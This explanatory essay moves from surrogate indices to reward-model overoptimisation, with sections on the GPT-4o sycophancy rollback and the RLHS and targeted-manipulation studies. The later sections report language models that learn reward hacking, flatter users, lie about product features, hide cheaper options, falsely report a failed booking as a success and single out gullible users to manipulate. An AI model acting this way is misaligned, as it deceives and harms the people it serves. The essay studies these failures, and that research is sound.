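An index's accuracy depends on its weights, which are easiest to estimate from old records of ordinary users. But a person with a lot of free time will use a service more both this week and next year, so the records make this week's use look like a cause of next year's. A company that uses these weights will overestimate the long-run benefit of getting people to click more this week.

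Sigerson and colleagues compared estimates of the long-term effect of ads with the results of a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service. They report that several methods based on ordinary records gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, even with detailed statistical controls. The effect also kept changing in size, and after a year it could be more than double what it had been after two months. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) reports that hidden differences between people biased the standard surrogate index for Job Corps, an American training programme. A corrected version came close to the experimental result, but it needed extra measurements to stand in for those differences.

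Weights from past experiments are usually more reliable. A company can compare early and late effects across many tests to see how they are related. But chance differences between groups can also make this comparison misleading. If a company splits users at random into two groups and changes nothing, one group may happen to contain more heavy users and so be more active both early and late. Across many such splits, the early differences will appear to predict the late ones, even though there are no effects to predict. One solution is to divide each experiment in half and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other, since the chance differences in the two halves are unrelated.

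Estimating the weights takes many long experiments, at least one per weight, and most companies don't have that many. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) propose a partial solution to having too many indicators. If dozens of measurements are noisy versions of a few underlying quantities, a regression that shrinks the weights can combine them without treating each as a separate cause. The method still requires that the treatment's whole effect on the long-run outcome go through those underlying quantities.

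Even good weights can go out of date. Suppose past tests found that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team that wants a high score could then send users a notification every seven days, and the old relation would no longer hold. This example, from Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, illustrates Goodhart's law. A team could also arrive at the same schedule without dishonesty, through trial and error, by keeping whatever scores well.

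A change can also affect the late outcome without going through the indicators, as the Bing bug did. In ordinary records, a user who clicks on a lot of ads may find them useful, so high revenue could predict more revenue later. During the bug, people clicked because the search results were bad. An index with a large weight on revenue would have recommended keeping the bug. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach for Estimating Long-Term Treatment* calculates the range of long-run effects that are possible when nobody knows how much of an effect bypasses the indicators, and applies this to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan. If the range includes zero, the early data aren't enough to tell whether the treatment helps.

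Choosing the best of many changes makes all these errors worse. If a team tests 100 useless changes and each measurement has a standard error of 1 percentage point, the best will seem to help by about 2.5 points on average. Testing the winner again on new users will expose this kind of luck but not a bad weight, because a change that won by producing more clickbait will produce more clickbait in the second test too.

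Still, an imperfect index can be better than none. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers to target. Choosing them to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice. A surrogate index estimated the average effect indistinguishably from actual revenue over 18 months. Decisions based on the index also gave similar results to decisions based on actual revenue, though Sigerson and colleagues note that this last comparison had little power to detect a difference.

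### When two indicators disagree

Suppose a search engine tests a new layout for two weeks. Revenue per user rises by 2% and sessions per user fall by 0.8%. The company's index predicts revenue over the next year, with a weight of 0.4 on early revenue and 0.9 on sessions. The predicted change is

0.4 × 2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.08%

so the company launches the layout. If the weight on sessions were 1.1, the prediction would be

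0.4 × 2 − 1.1 × 0.8 = −0.08%

and the company would reject it. The decision changes at a weight of exactly 1.

A large test can make the first answer look more certain than it is. With millions of users, the 95% interval for the index might run from +0.04% to +0.12%, which seems clearly positive. But this interval treats the weights as known. If the weight on sessions has a standard error of 0.2, the interval widens to about −0.24% to +0.40%. Adding users to the test would hardly narrow it, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the weight.

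Even an error of 0.08% can matter, because the company uses the same weights for every test and the errors don't cancel out. If the true weight is 1.1 and the company launches 100 changes like this one, each will look like a small improvement, but together they will cost it nearly 8% of its revenue.

Under Kohavi and colleagues' rule, to raise revenue only if sessions don't fall, the company would reject the layout whichever weight is right. That protects it from this mistake, but it would also miss a helpful change if the true weight is 0.9. The company could launch such changes to most users and keep a small random group on the old version for a year. This would measure the changes' combined effect directly and show whether the weights need correcting.

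## Language models trained against a learned score

The surrogate index turns a few early measurements into one predicted outcome. Developers of language models use something similar but let a neural network learn the whole prediction. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. To train it, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then adjust the network until its scores agree with the choices. They usually assume that

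P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so people prefer an answer that is 1 point ahead about 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead about 88% of the time.

The reward model can then score any number of new answers in place of people. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The other common method is to train the language model with RL to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods favour high-scoring answers that no person has judged, and some may score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

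### An experiment with an artificial judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far a developer can push the score before the answers get worse. Asking people at every stage would have been very expensive, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

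To measure how much the optimisation had changed the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers

The KL divergence from the original model is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 samples and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

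As KL grew, the proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, best-of-n would peak at about 1,400 samples but would not lose the whole gain until about 200 billion, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

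Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula fitted only to existing results. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. Training proxies on more comparisons also raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from training against the proxy, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

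Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare methods, though it works well within a single method.

The main limitation is that the gold judge was itself a reward model. The curves measure how far a small network drifts from a larger one, so they don't capture mistakes in the judgements that both imitate. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that people rewarded when it only appeared to grasp a ball. Chatbots trained on user ratings have a similar problem.

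### What later work has changed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that it appears even in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues hadn't found a tidy rule for the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL of K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

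√(min{log M, K})

Experiments tested the dependence on M using a gold judge with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The formula also shows how slowly extra data helps. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Allowing more KL without more data brings no further gain under the formula, whereas the gold score in the earlier experiment fell. The two results are compatible because the formula comes from a limit on what any policy can achieve with the data, and a policy that increasingly exploits the proxy's errors can do much worse.

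Some newer reward models give a written verdict with reasons instead of a single number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test from the quality of the language model it trains, because a reward model that does well on the test may not produce a good language model.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

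Regressional failure comes from noise. Selecting hard on an imperfect proxy always selects partly for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The players will be better than average at basketball, but their skill will be less exceptional than their height.

In extremal failure, optimisation leads to cases where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the goal doesn't hold. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for, so its readings track storm damage on ordinary days but not in a hurricane. Longer answers may be better across all the pairs people compared, but an answer ten times as long as any answer in those pairs may be tedious. Gao and colleagues think this mechanism caused most of the fall in the gold score.

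Causal failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise every pupil's grade without teaching them anything. The heart drugs in CAST removed the extra beats without removing the danger the beats had indicated, and they also did direct harm. Reward models may also reward features that merely accompany good answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

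Adversarial failure needs a second party with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The pump operator who puts the vibration sensor on a rubber mount does much the same. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

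### The best of 1,000

Regressional failure is simple to calculate. Suppose each answer has a true value V and the reward model's error is X, where V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score U = V + X then has a standard deviation of √2.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the best proxy score is about 3.24 × √2 = 4.6. Value and error have the same spread, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

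E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) = u/2

The winning answer is therefore worth about 2.3. That is well below its score of 4.6, but far better than a random answer, which is worth 0 on average. A perfect judge would have picked an answer worth 3.24. If the errors were three times as spread out as the values, the winner would score about 10.2 and be worth about 1.0.

With this kind of error, the selected output's expected gold score is a fixed fraction of its learned score, so more selection always raises the expected gold score a little. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that a different kind of error or a different mechanism must explain their results.

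### When a few errors are enormous

The normal distribution makes huge errors extremely rare. Under a heavy-tailed distribution they are rare but much more common than that. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for any x from 1 upwards, with the values still normal. The table shows the average results:

| Options | Score, normal error | Worth, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Worth, heavy-tailed error |
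|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | about 56 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 1,800 | 0.003 |

Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers helps whether or not the score's errors are heavy-tailed. But among 1,000 answers, the largest heavy-tailed error is usually far larger than the next, and the differences in true value are too small to affect which answer wins. The developer then usually picks the answer with the most inflated score, which is almost no better on average than one picked at random. So as the number of answers grows, the gain rises and then falls, even though error and value are independent.

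*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if a score's error is independent of an answer's value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of answers scoring above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found that when the value and the error both follow power laws and the error's tail is thicker, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

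To check whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normally distributed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings that it overrated, but found none with a score high enough to cause much trouble.

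This is mildly reassuring, but sampling can miss the rare errors that matter here, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think the independence assumption is probably false in practice, so their positive result may not apply to real reward models even if the errors are light-tailed.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) considered the requirement that a proxy never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

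One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The owner asks for only the attic and the bedroom, and this request is the proxy. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, because leaving out the kitchen never reverses a ranking.

This no longer holds if the robot can choose at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic too has a lower proxy score, 0.5, but is worth more to the owner, 1.5.

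Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can include random choices, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The result still holds when only policies with nearly the best proxy score are considered. It also holds for policies close to a trusted policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen, because these still include enough small variations for the proof to work.

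The theorem establishes that the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but not that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the loss will be large. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only ranking it reverses is between two policies that no one would ever use. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. They also proved that useful unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that aren't all alike.

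### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which optimising a proxy must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot optimises a fixed proxy that depends on only some of these attributes and increases with each of them.

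One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and wants to maximise their sum. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As they rise, the total at first rises too, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy can still go higher. If attributes can't fall below zero, it peaks with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

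Their theorem assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when more of one thing brings diminishing returns. It also assumes that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall far enough. Under these assumptions, fully optimising any such proxy pushes the person's utility below any given level. However, the theorem doesn't specify when the harm starts, so a designer who stops optimising early may get only the benefit. It also doesn't apply if the omitted attributes don't compete with the others for resources.

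Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could avoid changing the attributes the proxy omits, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Or the person could keep updating the proxy to include whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that this works if the robot changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. But the person needs to know the current state of everything they care about, so the update comes too late if damage to a community takes years to show.

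### Knowing when to stop

If the true reward rises before it falls, a developer could stop training near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues (2023) developed a rule for when to stop in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

In RL, optimizing a proxy can raise the true reward at first, then lower it once the policy reaches a limit on what it can do. Suppose a man wants to go north-east, but his compass is off and he walks north. In an open field, every step still takes him further north-east. Then he reaches a wall that runs west-north-west. Following it takes him further north, but he loses ground to the north-east. North represents the proxy, north-east the true reward, and the wall a limit on the policy. The angle between the two directions measures how much the proxy and the true reward disagree.

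The rule requires an upper limit on that angle. The agent stops as soon as a further gain in the proxy could lower some true reward within the limit. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this prevented every fall in the true reward. But because the rule allows for the worst case, the agent often stopped too soon and lost, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The exact calculation is also infeasible, so they used an approximation. The rule doesn't measure the angle, so if a proxy omits a late harm that nobody has measured, a developer can only guess at the limit.

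Developers of language models usually limit optimisation by subtracting from the score a penalty proportional to KL. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled at a lower KL, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The developer still has to decide how much KL to allow. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the allowed KL with log M, which would add about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in data.

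Developers can also collect fresh comparisons on the new answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing the same RL training into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would help only as much as going from one to two. They assumed, but didn't test, that α and β stay the same in every round.

### Staying near a trusted policy

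A KL penalty is supposed to keep a language model close to answers that the reward model can score accurately. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

If errors again have the 1/x² tail, one in a million of the original model's answers has an error above 1,000. If training makes such answers one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 2, and the KL is only about 0.006. If answers with errors above a million go from one in a trillion to one in a million, the average score also rises by about 2, and the KL is about 0.00001. So there are policies with very high scores and almost no KL whose answers are no better than before. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it often won't. Capping the reward rules them out.

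Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), use a different distance. They start from a base policy that is already acceptable, such as typical human driving, and assume only that the proxy and the true reward are correlated for that policy's behavior. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and doing worse than the base policy on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

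Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = the average of (new frequency / old frequency − 1)² over what the base policy does

A short calculation shows why it helps. Scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation, which must be positive. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. Changing the policy can shift the average error by at most √χ², so

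true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true reward must rise by at least 1. If χ² grows to 36 while the proxy gain grows only to 3.4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the one it started from.

Heavy-tailed errors are also harder to exploit under this penalty. Both changes to the language model above have a χ² of about 1, so moving to rarer and larger errors doesn't lower the penalty. But the bound requires a finite variance, so it doesn't apply to the 1/x² tail.

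Laidlaw and colleagues report better true reward in all their test environments. But as with early stopping, the guarantee depends on a number, here the correlation r, that someone has to estimate from the true outcome. A learned score that correlates highly with people's current judgements of an answer may not correlate with harm that appears a year later.

### Penalties that move a bias elsewhere

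Developers can directly correct a bias they know about. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, they can subtract a length penalty from its scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correction can shift the optimisation onto another bias.

They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters against a reward model, with no length penalty or with one of two sizes, and repeated each condition four times. These are the averages without a penalty and with the larger one:

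| Measurement | No penalty | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 = chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have called the penalty a success. Training without a penalty left confidence and open-ended accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that dropping caveats reduces the penalty by shortening the answer, and that reward models tend to score the resulting confident answers highly.

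But the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have harmed accuracy directly, perhaps because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. If so, the penalty was too strong, and a smaller one might have been fine. The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how common it is.

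Lamparth and colleagues also proved that the usual check on a correction, auditing the reward model on a fixed set of answers, can't detect the problem. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the audit set the same and changes only the language model that the developer then trains. Depending on that model, the correction may work cleanly, work but strengthen another bias, or make the answers worse, with or without strengthening another bias. The audit results are identical in every case, even if the audit includes the true reward of every answer in the set.

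The proof doesn't show whether a developer could learn more by auditing answers from the model they plan to train. Such an audit would probably help, but it would miss answers the model starts giving only after training.

An existing length correction, tested on five reward models, cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers in one test set. But an optimiser selects among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one.

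Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on corrections of this kind and found that none reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve found that the trained model improved but didn't check whether its other biases had changed.

They propose optimising against the corrected reward model, by best-of-n or a short training run, and then measuring the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They recommend running this test with at least two different language models. It would have detected the loss of accuracy in their own experiment. It can't detect a shift to a bias that nobody measures, or to one whose harm appears only after people have acted on the answers.

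## Chatbots trained on users' immediate approval

Developers usually train reward models on comparisons made by people hired to judge answers. They can also use ratings from a chatbot's own users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button next to a reply. These ratings cost nothing and come from the people the chatbot serves. But users often click before they have acted on the answer, so their approval is a short-horizon signal. In April 2025, OpenAI gave this signal a larger role in training ChatGPT and had to withdraw the updated model within days.

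### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million users a week. OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

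OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

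The post-mortem doesn't give the weights, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs data have 15% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher by 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. At 30%, its lead falls to 0.10. At 45%, the flattering reply leads by 0.35. So three changes that each shift 15% of the weight could pass when tested separately but produce a model that flatters users when combined.

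This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removes the thumbs signal while keeping the other changes. OpenAI also says that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

Most of OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style.

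OpenAI launched the update anyway because the A/B users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is sympathetic to OpenAI. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and points out that it feels risky to rely on a tester's hunch when almost everything else looks fine.

However, the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because such tests count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get them. A model that flatters people into clicking will do well in both training and testing. The testers' unease was one of the few signals that didn't depend on users' approval.

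Nesse's inequality for alarms implies that even a vague warning can be worth heeding when responding does little harm, and delaying a change to a model's personality by a few weeks does fairly little. But OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they usually feel uneasy about such models, acting on every doubt would delay most releases.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and let interested users try some models before launch. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good. These changes should make it easier to catch a flattering model before release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, contained OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and a more ambitious promise to "heavily weight long-term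 user satisfaction". But it didn't explain how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction, and the later list of improvements doesn't include that promise.

### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters learn the outcome before giving their verdict. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper in an online store. The store has three versions of a product, such as three televisions, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot can see the full list, so the shopper has to ask. The shopper has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and may also want to pay as little as possible. Some features are missing from the list, and if the shopper asks about one of them, the honest answer is that the chatbot doesn't know.

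The true utility of a conversation depends on what the shopper buys:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable item, divided by the price paid, for buying something that does

Suppose television A has 8K resolution and costs $1,860, B has only 4K and costs $1,010, and C has 8K and costs $1,438. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1.

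The advisers were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, simulated the outcome and gave the ratings. It visited two stores and chose the one whose service it rated more satisfactory. It made this choice either straight after the conversations or, in the condition Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, after finding out whether the item it had bought met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, used 10,000 of them for training, and tested the advisers on 1,200 other scenarios.

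They trained the advisers with two methods. PPO is an RL method that uses a reward model, and DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Method | When the rater chose | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
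| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell to an average of −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below 0, so at least 71% of the shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement and would have done better to buy nothing. In one transcript, the adviser recommended the cheapest television to a shopper who needed 8K and claimed it had that resolution, though the adviser's list didn't specify one.

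With partial hindsight, true utility rose during training instead. Satisfaction was much lower than with immediate ratings, so a company choosing between the two advisers by satisfaction would have picked the one that misled customers.

Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern when it recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on shopping also had some effect on unrelated tests. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the model averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

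### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then replaced the simulated shopper with people. They recruited 200 participants online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used an adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided what to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it.

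| Measurement | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

The two advisers' first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that measured only those ratings would have found no difference between them, even though most buyers came to regret one adviser but not the other. For the adviser trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings also did not correlate significantly with true utility.

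The later differences are much too large to be due to chance among these participants, but ten scenarios are a small sample of shopping problems. Participants received $1.10 for about five minutes, didn't spend their own money, and were given the requirement by the experimenters. Real shoppers might check a product page before spending $1,000. The study also had no group with the original, untrained adviser, so it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to harm from training on immediate ratings rather than benefit from training with hindsight.

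### Why does hindsight help?

A shopper who rates advice before seeing the outcome has to predict how the purchase will turn out:

immediate rating = the utility the shopper expects, given what the shopper believes after the conversation

The adviser can raise this rating by giving better advice or by making the shopper too optimistic. Hindsight replaces the shopper's prediction with a simulated result:

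hindsight rating = the utility the simulator predicts for what the shopper decided to do

The simulator predicts how a given purchase turns out without using the conversation, so the adviser's claims can't improve the predicted outcome of that purchase. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. If the adviser admits this, the shopper buys nothing, and both the expected and the actual utility are 0. If the adviser claims that the cheapest one has 8K, the shopper expects a utility of 1 and gets −1. The lie therefore earns a higher rating than the truth if the shopper rates the adviser immediately, but a lower one in hindsight, after seeing the simulated outcome. That outcome corrects the shopper's forecast, as burnt feet would correct the plan of Morsella's runner.

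The adviser still has some influence over the rating, because the rater remembers the conversation as well as the outcome and may give credit for charm. The argument also assumes that the shopper's preferences are fixed, so it covers an adviser that lies about a television but not one that gradually changes what the shopper wants.

### Where the simulation can fail

A simulator will sometimes be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes matter less than expected because they don't depend on what the adviser says, so they give the adviser no incentive to distort anything. To test this, they had the small Llama-2-7B also simulate the outcomes. Its simulations were less accurate, but true utility with PPO still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large simulator, and the difference could be due to chance.

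The argument is right about lies but doesn't cover every way to exploit a mistake. The adviser can't change the simulator's predictions, but it can influence what the shopper decides, and so which prediction determines its reward. If the simulator always overestimates how happy people are with extended warranties, training will reward the adviser for selling warranties. This is a form of Goodhart's law with the simulator as the proxy. The shopping experiment hardly tests for this problem, because the outcome is just whether an item has a listed feature. A simulator can't get that very wrong, and it is much easier to predict than whether someone will be glad to have left a marriage.

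With partial hindsight, the shopper sees only the item they bought. In one transcript, a shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The adviser trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and claimed that nothing else qualified. The shopper bought it, found that its racks were adjustable, and had no way to learn that the other model cost $180 less. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight might still encourage an adviser to conceal prices.

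Harms can also appear after the simulation stops. Liang and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between r_min and r_max, stopping after N steps changes the difference between two advisers' returns by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, this limit is about 72 after 100 steps, out of a possible range of 200, and less than 0.01 after 1,000 steps. But the limit shrinks only because later rewards are discounted, so the theorem doesn't help someone who gives late harms the same weight as early ones. A nine-day simulation of the pump would end before the breakdown.

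The experiments simulate a single purchase, so they can't show whether someone who consults the same adviser every day for a year becomes worse at making decisions.

The raters in training were language models, which might not react as people do. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same store as the model every time. The model's choices about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten agreements out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals. The human study is better evidence, because people did benefit from the adviser that a language model had rated. It is still weak evidence about topics where people's reactions vary more than they do about dishwashers.

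### Learning which users to manipulate

Shoppers in these experiments were mostly vulnerable in the same way, because they couldn't see the list. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit people whose weaknesses few others share.

Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from simulated users. In the four settings tested, users told a therapist chatbot about a temptation such as drugs or violence, tried to book a ticket, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. When every user gave exploitable feedback, the model behaved harmfully in all four settings within a few rounds of training.

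In the booking task, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so none of this required long-term planning. Short-sighted training therefore wouldn't remove the incentive when flattery is rewarded in the next reply.

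In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. These users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do what tempted them, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on it. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

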